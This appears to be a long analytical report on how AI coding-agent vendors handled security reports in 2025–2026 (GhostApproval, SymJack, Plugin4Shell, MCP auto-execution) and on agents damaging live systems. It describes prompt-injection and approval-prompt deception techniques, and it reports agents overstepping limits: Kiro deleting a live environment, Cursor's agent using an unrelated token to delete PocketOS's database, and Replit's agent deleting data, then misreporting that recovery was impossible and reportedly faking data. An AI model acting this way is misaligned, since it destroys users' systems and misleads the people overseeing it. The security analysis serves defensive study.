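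The browser flaws suggest that vendors hadn't adopted Marzouk's broader principle of checking how an agent changes the safety of everything around it. They don't prove that vendors ignored IDEsaster, because vendors may have protected their settings files well during 2026 and then made a different mistake in a newer feature. Repeating Marzouk's tests on current versions would show whether the original flaws have become rarer. In September 2026, a month before Weizman's report, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported another shared flaw.

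Marzouk told Resilient Cyber that the same gap probably exists beyond editors, in cloud environments, collaboration software and build pipelines (the automated systems that test and publish code). CyberScoop reported in December 2025 that the security company Aikido had found AI coding tools were regularly bringing untrusted text into such pipelines, where models treated it as instructions.

Competition may also keep vendors inexperienced. By the time a vendor learns to protect one feature, it has added a browser, a new kind of connection or an automatic mode that nobody has studied for long. If rivals force it to keep adding features at that speed, it will always be inexperienced with its newest ones. Slowing down wouldn't prevent every surprise, but a vendor could keep the agent away from a new feature until someone has checked what the two can do together.

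## Why did vendors answer similar security reports differently?

When Forever Security reported flaws in built-in browsers, Microsoft rejected the report because users must first say they trust a project, while Cursor fixed its flaw. The two flaws weren't identical, which may explain the different responses. Reports from the cloud-security company Wiz allow a better comparison, because in early 2026 it reported one kind of flaw to six vendors within three weeks. The flaw let an approval prompt name a different file from the one the agent changed.

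Wiz made the flaw public on 8 July. Its *GhostApproval* includes a timeline of its reports and the vendors' replies and fixes. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, so the vendors were responding to a warning about possible harm.

### The six responses

| Vendor and product | Wiz's report (2026) | First reply | Result by 8 July | What the user saw |
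|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | 6 March | Fixed 27 May, with a CVE | An undo button, after the change |
| Google, Antigravity | 26 February | 26 February | Fixed 22 May, CVE undecided | A prompt naming the wrong file |
| Cursor | 27 February | 2 March | Fixed 5 June, with a CVE | A prompt naming the wrong file |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | 24 February | No fix | Nothing |
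| Cognition, Windsurf | 2 March | 23 June | No fix | Accept and reject buttons, after the change |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 14 February | 15 February | Rejected, though later versions show a warning | A prompt naming the wrong file |

AWS, Google and Cursor took 83, 85 and 98 days to release their fixes, which Wiz calls prompt. Only three of the six vendors chose to fix the flaw, though Wiz calls this a majority.

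Anthropic answered that the user had approved the change. Google and Cursor also showed a prompt before changing the file (see the last column), so they could have said the same, but they didn't. The makers of Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment couldn't have given that answer, because Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before offering a choice, and Augment never asked.

The seriousness of the flaw doesn't explain which vendors fixed it. It was most serious in Augment and Windsurf, which gave their users the least protection, yet neither had a fix more than four months after Wiz's report. Cognition, Windsurf's owner, took 113 days to confirm that it had received the report. Google, which had built Antigravity from Windsurf's code, fixed Antigravity a month before Cognition replied.

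The silence from Augment and Cognition is hard to interpret. They may have had too few people to handle reports, or they may have been working on a fix without telling Wiz. Neither company argued that users were responsible.

### Wiz's owner

Google agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz for $32 billion and completed the purchase in March 2026. By the time Wiz published its findings, it belonged to Google, one of the six vendors it was comparing, and the other five were Google's competitors. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it isn't obvious that Google would benefit from making Anthropic look bad.

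There is little sign that Wiz favored Google. It rated the flaw in Google's Antigravity critical, as it did Cursor's, and Google took about as long as AWS to release a fix. Wiz praised Google for engaging constructively, but it praised AWS too. Google's ownership of Wiz matters more for Wiz's suggestion that Google, AWS and Cursor took the better approach, since that supports Google's decision. Wiz also sells software that detects this kind of attack, and advertises it in the same report.

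The dates and quotations in Wiz's account are easier to trust than its framing. AWS publicly confirmed its fix, and Wiz published both Anthropic's rejection of the report and a later statement in which Anthropic disputed part of the account.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic rejected the report within a day. It argued that users must confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts there, and that in Wiz's scenario the user also explicitly approves a permission prompt inside a folder that contains a malicious file. Anthropic concluded that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the company had never promised that Claude Code would protect users against it.

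There is a stronger case for this position than Anthropic made in its short reply. A project that a user trusts can usually run code anyway. If a stranger's project contains a malicious test script, a developer who asks the agent to run "npm test" will run it, even if every edit prompt shows the correct file name. A vendor that promised safety inside a malicious project would have to protect against every script, setting and package in it. Asking the user once, before anything runs, whether to trust the project gives the vendor a security boundary it can defend.

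But Claude Code still asks before each edit in a trusted folder, because something can go wrong there, for example when a developer's own project includes a document that someone else wrote. These prompts also let a cautious person trust a folder enough to work in it while refusing particular changes.

Wiz objects to the second step because a user can't consent to a change if the prompt describes a different one. A banking app that showed one payee and paid another couldn't reasonably blame the customer for pressing "confirm". In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the file as a settings file, but the prompt showed only the harmless name. The program had the information the user needed but didn't show it.

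Wiz doesn't claim to have settled the question. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a choice between protecting users from a deceptive project and leaving them to judge it. A vendor can also take a middle position, leaving the decision to the user but remaining responsible for describing it accurately.

Showing the real file name would have given people who read prompts a chance to refuse. It wouldn't have protected every user, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command even though the prompt showed it.

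### A warning that already existed

On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that an internal review had led it to add a warning about such files to Claude Code on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. The warning was in the dialog for editing and writing files, starting with version 2.1.32. Anthropic also said its earlier refusal to comment on the change had been an automatic reply from the system that sorts incoming reports.

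If that is right, Anthropic had already decided the problem was worth guarding against when it said the problem was outside its threat model. These decisions are compatible because a company can add a safeguard without promising it will always work. But telling Wiz in February that the warning existed would have been more useful than rejecting the report on principle. The person who handled the report may not have known about the warning.

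Wiz says it tested Claude Code 2.1.42, which came after 2.1.32 and should have contained the warning. The warning may not have covered Wiz's particular case, Anthropic may have accidentally broken it in a later update, or Wiz may have listed the wrong version. Wiz says that versions from 2.1.173 onward identify the real file and warn users before writing to sensitive files.

Anthropic had made at least some of the change to Claude Code's warnings by May, when another company described new ones. ITPro dates the new warning later, to around the time Wiz revealed its findings.

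### Did vendors keep to their positions?

If a vendor's reply reflects a settled view of what users are responsible for, it should give similar answers to similar reports.

AWS had handled comparable flaws in 2025. Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, described how planted text could make Amazon Q Developer and Kiro leak data or run code. AWS released fixes on 17 July, 29 July and 1 August that made the products ask for confirmation before certain actions. It published a security bulletin on 7 October, more than two months after the last fix.

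AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) refers to "prompt injection issues" and lists no CVEs. It emphasizes the conditions an attack requires, such as a user's "intentional access to a malicious file". It also recommends that customers set up their own security controls under AWS's shared responsibility model, in which AWS secures the service and customers secure their use of it. Kiro's new confirmation applied only in Supervised mode, so it did not protect users who ran the agent in Autopilot mode.

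By contrast, AWS gave the GhostApproval flaw a CVE and told customers that most of them wouldn't need to do anything, because the software would update itself. AWS changed the product both times, but it was more willing to call the later problem a vulnerability. The later flaw may also have been easier to classify, because programmers have known for decades that a program can follow a disguised link to the wrong file.

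*SymJack* (2026), a report by the security company Adversa AI, is a stricter test because it involved the same kind of disguised link. It showed on 26 May that a developer who approved what looked like copying a harmless file could be changing the agent's own settings. The technique worked on command-line agents from six companies.

Google declined the report, arguing that people who download a malicious project and approve a command are attacking themselves, and that the agent was working as intended. Google had fixed the similar flaw in Antigravity four days before Adversa published this reply.

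One difference between the two cases might justify Google's answers, although the developer giving approval is equally misled in both. Antigravity's own dialog named the wrong file. In the command-line products, the dialog showed the exact command the computer would run, and the deception was in the files the command referred to. The same command would also have fooled a person who typed it by hand.

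Google's reason also doesn't cover every situation Adversa AI described. Some companies run agents in automated build pipelines that trust the project and approve every action without a person present. The attack needed no human approval in those pipelines, so users were not attacking themselves.

Cursor closed Adversa's report as a duplicate because another researcher had already reported the underlying flaw, but it acknowledged that Adversa had found a different way to exploit it. Ten days after Adversa published, Cursor released its fix for the flaw Wiz had reported. OpenAI closed the report about Codex as a false positive, calling the attack theoretical and pointing out that the user approves the command. GitHub and xAI hadn't replied by 27 May, when Adversa last updated its account.

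Anthropic rejected this report as well. Its reward program for researchers excluded using such links to get around permission prompts, and Anthropic again held that a user who trusts a folder is responsible for its contents. Adversa thinks the exclusion was meant for links that developers set up on their own machines, not malicious links in a stranger's project, but it acknowledges that both readings fit the rules.

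A few weeks later, Claude Code changed anyway. Adversa AI compared versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129 and found that the newer one warned users before a command touched Claude Code's own settings. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its warning dated from February, because that warning was in the dialog for edits and Adversa's technique used a terminal command. The change was incomplete. For one settings file, the new prompt still showed the link's name instead of the real file's. For private keys, the only warning was in the wording of an option to allow future access, which a hurried user could easily miss.

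Anthropic's argument depends on asking users whether they trust a folder, and Adversa had also criticized that question. Earlier in May, it found that Claude Code's dialog used to warn users about MCP servers that a project would start, but no longer did from version 2.1. Without that warning, it is harder for users to judge a project, which Anthropic relies on them to do.

### When the user hadn't approved anything

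Anthropic and OpenAI answered these reports by pointing out that a user had approved something. Other reports from 2026 show what the companies did when they couldn't make that argument.

The security company Manifold found that a project's settings could make an agent run a command on the developer's machine without asking. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight such flaws in seven command-line agents. In Claude Code, the command ran before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed that flaw, but a second method still worked when Manifold checked again on 1 September.

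That day OpenAI published three CVEs for the same kind of flaw in Codex, crediting three other groups of researchers. In describing one, OpenAI stressed that the command ran "without a user-approval prompt". It had dismissed SymJack by pointing out that there was an approval, so it seems to have applied the same rule both times.

Anthropic fixed part of this problem in November 2025, when it stopped Claude Code from running the command before the user had agreed to trust the folder. But The Hacker News reports that the old behavior was back in the version of 25 June 2026. Someone probably rearranged the program's startup without realizing that the order mattered, since a change of policy is unlikely.

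Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex on their makers' own projects with the default settings. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* points out that the vendors therefore couldn't blame users for misconfiguring the agents. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three companies released protections. Anthropic issued several patches and a CVE. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the highest possible severity, and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present.

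The vendors may have acted because users weren't at fault, but they also had more to lose than usual. An attack on Anthropic's own code would harm Anthropic. The vendor would bear nearly all of much of the damage (λ close to 1 in the rule for skipping a review), so even a vendor that cared only about its own losses would act.

### A plugin flaw in four agents

The next flaw mostly endangered users. Many people extend their agents with other people's plugins. A plugin catalog can restrict the agent to the exact version that someone reviewed, so that the plugin's author can't add harmful code later. In September 2026, researchers at the security company AIR showed that Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot requested the reviewed version but didn't check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code. The Information reported this shared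 flaw that month.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* emphasizes that being careful didn't protect users. Someone could install a reviewed plugin from a trusted catalog, approve nothing further, and still run an attacker's code. AIR sells protection against bad plugins and says its own customers were safe, but the fixes that Anthropic and OpenAI released support its finding.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes how each vendor responded after AIR contacted all four in June. Anthropic released its fix on 16 June and confirmed it to AIR the next day. AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August. Google confirmed on 4 August that it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, which it had released about 14 months earlier. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code that compares what arrived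 with what the agent requested.

GitHub's documentation makes Microsoft's inaction harder to defend. According to Digital Matters, the documentation describes plugins pinned to a reviewed version as immune to later changes in the plugin's source. GitHub had therefore promised a protection that Copilot didn't provide, which rules out the otherwise fair defence that a vendor never promised to protect users from a particular attack. Digital Matters found no sign of a fix in Copilot's published changes by 27 September. An unannounced fix is possible, since Anthropic's own release notes for 16 June listed nine items without mentioning the plugin flaw.

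| Vendor | GhostApproval (user approves an edit) | SymJack (user approves a command) | Project settings run a command (no approval) | Substituted plugin (no approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rejected, but says a warning existed | Rejected, then added warnings | Fixed one route, another still open on 1 September | Fixed in June |
| Google | Fixed Antigravity | Declined for its command-line agents | Not listed | Will not fix Gemini CLI |
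| Cursor | Fixed | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Not tested | Declined | Fixed, with three CVEs | Fixed by August |
| Microsoft (GitHub Copilot) | Not tested | No reply by 27 May | Not listed | No fix reported by late September |

Anthropic and OpenAI rejected reports in which a user had approved the action, and they fixed most of the flaws that needed no approval. Google's answers don't follow that pattern, and there are too few answers from Microsoft to tell whether they do.

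### Do publicity and competition speed up patches?

Economists have studied flaws in older kinds of software to learn why some vendors patch faster than others. Two 2010 papers by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and others are directly relevant to these cases.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that making a flaw public made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of patching each day, customers would wait 100 days on average, and raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the wait to 40 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. The data combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws, and CERT, a US center that passes such reports to vendors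 and later publishes them.

AWS, Google and Cursor may have fixed GhostApproval because they expected Wiz to publish it. All three fixed it before Wiz published, taking between 83 and 98 days, and researchers often give vendors about 90 days before going public. However, Wiz mentions no deadline, and the similar timing could be a coincidence. Cognition replied 15 days before publication, after months of silence, which also looks like a response to approaching publicity. Anthropic's plugin fix is harder to explain this way, because it came three months before AIR published.

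The second paper is designed much like Wiz's comparison. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang (2010) examined whether vendors patched a shared flaw sooner when more vendors had it. Vendors did patch sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. They also patched sooner when more companies in other markets had it. One likely reason is that any vendor's patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against everyone who hasn't patched.

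This finding complicates the idea that competition harms security. A race for customers could lead a vendor to skip a security review before release and then hurry to patch the resulting flaws, as *Sell First, Fix Later* predicts.

The effects may be weaker for coding agents. CERT's records mostly concern flaws that everyone agreed were flaws, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disputed whether there was anything to patch. Silent fixes also weaken the pressure one vendor's patch puts on the others, because attackers and customers don't learn about the flaw from a release note that doesn't mention it. Six direct rivals shared the GhostApproval flaw, but Augment and Cognition still had no patch after four months. Patches should have come quickly if the second paper's result fully applied to coding agents.

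### Costs, principle or confusion?

Vendors may call a risk the user's responsibility because they don't want to pay for it. After release, a vendor that cares only about profit compares the cost of a fix with its share of the harm the fix would prevent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each rejected at least one report about GhostApproval or SymJack, which would mostly hurt users. But all three acted when Meged's attacks threatened their own projects.

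But the plugin flaw would mostly have hurt users too, and Anthropic fixed it the same month it learned of the flaw, before any publicity. This is only weak evidence against cost-shifting, because a vendor that expected to pay for 1% of the harm might still add one line of code. Better evidence would come from a flaw that harms only users and whose fix would require a larger sacrifice from the vendor, such as giving the agent less access.

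Anthropic and OpenAI may instead be dividing responsibility reasonably between themselves and the user, which would explain why their answers depend on whether the user approved the action. Anthropic also applied this rule before its dispute with Wiz, so it evidently didn't invent the rule to get rid of Wiz's report. Adversa AI recounts that in 2025 the security company Check Point showed that a project could start MCP servers before the user had agreed to trust the project. That flaw received a CVE, and Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer.

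A vendor can follow a rule consistently and still have chosen it to save money. Whether the rule is fair depends on what the user sees. Anthropic's answer to SymJack is defensible because the prompt showed the command accurately, but its answer to GhostApproval is much weaker because Claude Code's dialog showed the wrong file.

Some of the differences may come from how companies process reports. OpenAI and Anthropic received Adversa's reports through Bugcrowd and HackerOne, companies that run reward programs for vendors. Reviewers there decide whether each report qualifies under the program's rules, while the vendor's engineers may decide separately whether to change the product. That would explain why Anthropic rejected two reports about misleading prompts but still added warnings for both. Google may have given opposite answers because different people read similar reports.

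Confusion could explain almost any set of answers, so it is hard to test. If it were the main cause, vendors should also sometimes accept reports that their rules exclude, but researchers have little reason to publish complaints about being accepted. Anthropic's record best fits a settled rule that was poorly communicated, while Google's better fits inconsistent handling. Neither record rules out that the company wanted to save money.

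How a vendor classifies a report also affects people who never read about the dispute. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, advises treating a coding agent as untrusted code that an attacker may be able to steer. A company that follows this advice still needs to know which updates are urgent, and many companies use CVEs to decide. The plugin flaw had no CVE in any of the four agents when Digital Matters checked, so a company still running an old version of Claude Code would have had no entry showing that it needed to update.

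## What happened when agents were connected to cloud accounts and live systems?

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far before any known attack used them. But agents connected to cloud accounts and live systems have done real damage, sometimes with no attacker involved.

An attack shows that someone could get past the vendor's protections. When an agent makes a destructive mistake on its own, the main question is why it had enough access to do the damage. When researchers report a flaw before anyone exploits it, they can only guess how much harm it could cause.

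| Case | Kind | What was at risk | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Attack | Users' files and cloud accounts | None, because the planted code contained an error |
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent error | A live database | Deleted, later recovered |
| Kiro at AWS, December 2025 | Agent error | A live AWS service | A 13-hour interruption in one region |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent error | A company's hosting account | Live database deleted, later recovered |
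| Gemini Cloud Assist, reported December 2024 | Flaw found first | Users' passwords and information about their cloud accounts | None reported |
| Amazon Q's MCP flaw, reported April 2026 | Flaw found first | Cloud keys on developers' machines | None reported |
| Azure SRE Agent, April and August 2026 | Flaws found first | Information and permissions in Azure | None reported |

### The attack on Amazon Q

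*Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that on 13 July 2025, a hacker using the name lkmanka58 added code to the public repository for Amazon Q's VS Code extension. The extension had nearly a million installs. The code contained an instruction for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS then released the altered extension as version 1.84.0.

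The revised version of AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to a GitHub access token with more permissions than it needed. The token was in CodeBuild, an AWS service that automatically tests and packages software. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) explained that a stranger who proposed a change to the extension could obtain the token while CodeBuild was testing that change. Anyone with the token could alter the extension's code, and the release process automatically included the alteration.

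A syntax error prevented the planted code from running. The hacker told reporters that the code was a wiper "designed to be defective as a warning", according to SC Media. AWS didn't say whether it believed this. Either way, AWS's own checks had let the code through, and customers were safe because of the hacker's syntax error.

AWS published its first bulletin on the evening of 23 July, hours after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* made the attack public. The bulletin said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that it had not affected any end users. Two days later, AWS wrote that it had distributed malicious code with the extension and that customers should stop using version 1.84.0.

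AWS may simply have learned more in those two days. In another version of the bulletin, quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*, AWS said it found the change through "a deeper forensic analysis". But even the first version listed 1.84 as affected and announced a replacement, so AWS already knew that this was more than an attempt.

Publicity seems to have sped up the announcement, but AWS had already finished the repair before the article appeared. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* argues that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers immediately. A former AWS manager thought the silence was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code. The delay fits the weak-liability explanation, since a vendor that owes its customers nothing has little reason to announce bad news. But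 AWS may also have thought a notice was unnecessary because the code couldn't run.

Most of this incident could have happened without an agent. If Amazon Q had been an ordinary extension, the hacker could have planted destructive code, and AWS would have released that too. Wiz notes that attackers had already used a similar technique against a popular add-on for GitHub's automation service. Because Amazon Q was an agent, though, the hacker could write a few sentences of English asking it to find and delete things across a computer and a cloud account. A reviewer looking for suspicious code might not recognize those sentences as dangerous.

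The incident is best explained as an ordinary engineering mistake. Competition is a poor explanation for the token's broad permissions, because reducing them takes little time and doesn't hold back any feature. A security review of the agent might not have helped much, since the weakness was in the system that built and released it. In the rule for skipping a review, Δp would have been small unless the reviewers also examined that system.

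Similar mistakes followed, as this explanation predicts. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes a later CodeBuild weakness that could have let attackers take over AWS's own repositories. AWS responded in 2026 by auditing all its open-source repositories for the same misconfiguration and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it.

### When AWS's agent broke an AWS service

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to the live Cost Explorer system, which customers use to track their AWS spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to four people cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The interruption affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder.

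Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

In its reply, Amazon disputes the cause but doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions would probably have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a problem. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That could be true, but testing it would require comparing how many serious errors agents and people make per change.

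Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this one didn't. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, argues that giving an agent a human operator's permissions was a structural decision, not user error. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so it evidently considered the lack of a second approver part of the problem.

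The two companies also disagree about whether there was a second incident. The Financial Times reported that Amazon Q Developer had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements are consistent only if something went wrong but Amazon doesn't count it as affecting AWS.

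The Kiro incident doesn't fit the weak-liability explanation well. AWS made the agent and ran the service, so it would have borne an unusually high share of the harm (λ) from a serious failure, yet it let the agent work without a second person's approval. But Cost Explorer doesn't run customers' websites or store their files, so even a company that expected to bear all the harm might not have protected it very carefully.

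Inexperience fits the evidence better, because Amazon added checks after the incident. Pressure from managers may have contributed. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked whether they did. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". But no one in the Financial Times' report said the target had led an engineer to skip a check.

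Kiro's developers later described a more cautious way to use an agent on live systems. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent investigated and wrote a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, then left the decision to the engineer on call. The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. Those other calls could include the most useful actions, but an agent that mostly reads logs can evidently save an engineer a lot of work.

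At AWS's December 2026 conference, a year after the interruption, chief executive Matt Garman made governance, observability and security a key focus of the company's agent strategy, according to *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026). AWS may have learned from its own experience, but it also sells these controls to customers.

### Who was responsible for PocketOS's database?

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which was on Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* confirms the date.

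In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described how an agent deleted the company's production data in nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a way to do this, and found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to delete production data.

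The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies to collect their cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS and its customers had already spent days dealing with the loss. Abdelwahab explained in a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate emergency backups at another site. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

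Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, but *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane. Each of the four parties could have done something to prevent the deletion or make it less harmful.

| Party | What it controlled | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the customer | Where it kept the token and its backups | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach, and a recent backup elsewhere |
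| Cursor, the tool maker | What the agent could do without approval | Blocking the request or asking the user first |
| Anthropic, the model maker | How the model behaves when it meets an obstacle | A model that stopped and asked for help |
| Railway, the cloud host | What the token allowed, and whether a deletion could be undone | A narrower token, or a delay before deletion |

The case against PocketOS is that it left a powerful token where an agent could find it and relied on Railway for its recent backups. Crane replied that Railway hadn't warned PocketOS how powerful the token was when PocketOS created it. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but Abdelwahab acknowledged that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access.

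A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Railway's project tokens could be limited to one environment, such as production, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe a way to limit them to one kind of action. If PocketOS needed to manage its production web addresses, a token for that environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the production database.

Crane argues that Cursor advertised protections against destructive actions and that they failed. The strength of this complaint depends on whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without asking, which Crane doesn't say. If it had, PocketOS gave up one of the protections itself. Otherwise, either Cursor failed to ask or someone approved the command.

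Crane also relies on what he calls the agent's written confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards produces a plausible explanation that may not describe what led to the decision. The rule the agent quoted was also about destructive commands in Git, which stores versions of code, so it didn't clearly cover deleting a storage volume. Crane's better lesson, elsewhere in the post, is that instructions to a model are only advice and that protections have to be built into the systems it uses.

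Anthropic's part is the hardest to judge. Crane had paid for Anthropic's best model at the time, and it still took a drastic step nobody had asked for. Model makers can make such behavior less common, but a cloud host that relied on every model always behaving well would eventually lose somebody's data.

Railway probably had the easiest way to prevent the loss. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API, which programs use to send requests to Railway, deleted volumes immediately. Railway added the same delay to the API within days of the incident.

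The old design made sense before agents because people using a website sometimes click the wrong button, while a script normally does only what its author wrote. A coding agent uses the API as a script does, but it can misunderstand its task. Railway had therefore made the same kind of mistake that Marzouk found in code editors by leaving an existing feature unchanged after agents began using it. Abdelwahab wrote that the assumptions behind the API were "getting stretched".

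That supports the inexperience explanation, as does Railway's quick change for all its customers. Competition may also have played a part. Crane notes that Railway promoted its MCP server to users of coding agents the day before the deletion, and claims that customers had been asking for more limited tokens for years. Abdelwahab says the MCP server uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. The agent didn't use that server, so the new product didn't cause the deletion. But Railway was encouraging customers to use agents on its platform before it had made its older API safe for agents.

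User demand explains little of the access PocketOS's agent had. The company wanted an agent that could work in staging. Nobody had asked for the ability to search unrelated files for a production key, and the task didn't require it.

### When one company supplied everything

Replit sells an AI agent together with hosting and a database for the apps the agent builds. In July 2025, the agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing the product. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish-language post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, says the database held executive contacts and that Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days.

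The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, but the Spanish post credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs with made-up data and reports, according to NDTV.

Lemkin wrote on 18 July that he would never trust Replit again. By 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had written that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from those used by live apps, improved its system for restoring data, and worked on a mode in which the agent could only plan.

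Replit supplied the agent, the database and the permissions connecting them, so it had nobody else to blame for the lack of separation. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed two vendors, and Railway stressed in its account that the agent had bypassed protections Railway had already built. A vendor that supplies the whole system probably has a larger λ, because customers know whom to hold responsible. But two cases can't establish this, and Replit also had a reason to respond quickly because Lemkin has a large following among software companies.

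Both deletions happened because the agent could reach production while doing development work. Replit announced its fix nine months before Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database, but that fix couldn't protect customers whose systems combined several companies' products.

Other companies have had similar accidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. The count doesn't show how often such accidents happen, which also depends on how many agents worked without incident. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had reportedly wiped a finished season after getting access to the production server.

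### Did Amazon Q users agree to the risk?

Amazon Q's extension had another serious flaw in 2026. Wiz found it, and no one is known to have exploited it first. A project could include a file listing MCP servers, which are programs for the agent to use. Amazon Q started the listed programs even if a stranger had written the file. The programs received the developer's current credentials, which could include keys to AWS and other cloud accounts.

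*MCP Auto-Execution* reports that Wiz researchers captured an active AWS session in a test. An attacker's options would then depend on the developer's permissions, which might cover anything from one small server in a student's account to a whole company's systems in an administrator's. The flaw, CVE-2026-12957, received a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

Wiz and AWS disagree about whether the user was asked for consent. According to Wiz, Amazon Q started the programs with "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check". AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted".

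Both descriptions could be partly right. A developer might have answered VS Code's own question about trusting the folder without seeing one from Amazon Q. But Wiz also wrote that no trust check stopped the programs from starting in an untrusted folder, which contradicts AWS. Someone could settle this by opening a project in the old version, refusing to trust it, and seeing whether the programs start.

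The Hacker News, like AWS, says the user trusts the project first, but it also notes Wiz's point that the user wasn't asked separately about the MCP servers. Even if AWS is right, this matters because a developer who trusts a project enough to open it hasn't necessarily agreed to start an unknown program with the keys to a company's cloud account.

AWS received the report on 20 April and released a fix on 12 May, 22 days later, compared with 83 days for GhostApproval. Amazon Q now warns about an untrusted MCP server and lets the user reject its command before it runs. Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report over the trust question, but AWS didn't use that reason to reject this one. AWS also fixed the flaw even though it was retiring the extension, whereas Google didn't fix the plugin flaw in Gemini CLI.

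AWS's response is weak evidence against the idea that vendors leave risks with users whenever they can, because the fix was cheap and the affected users were AWS's own cloud customers. An attacker who took over their accounts could leave AWS with support costs, disputed bills and lost business.

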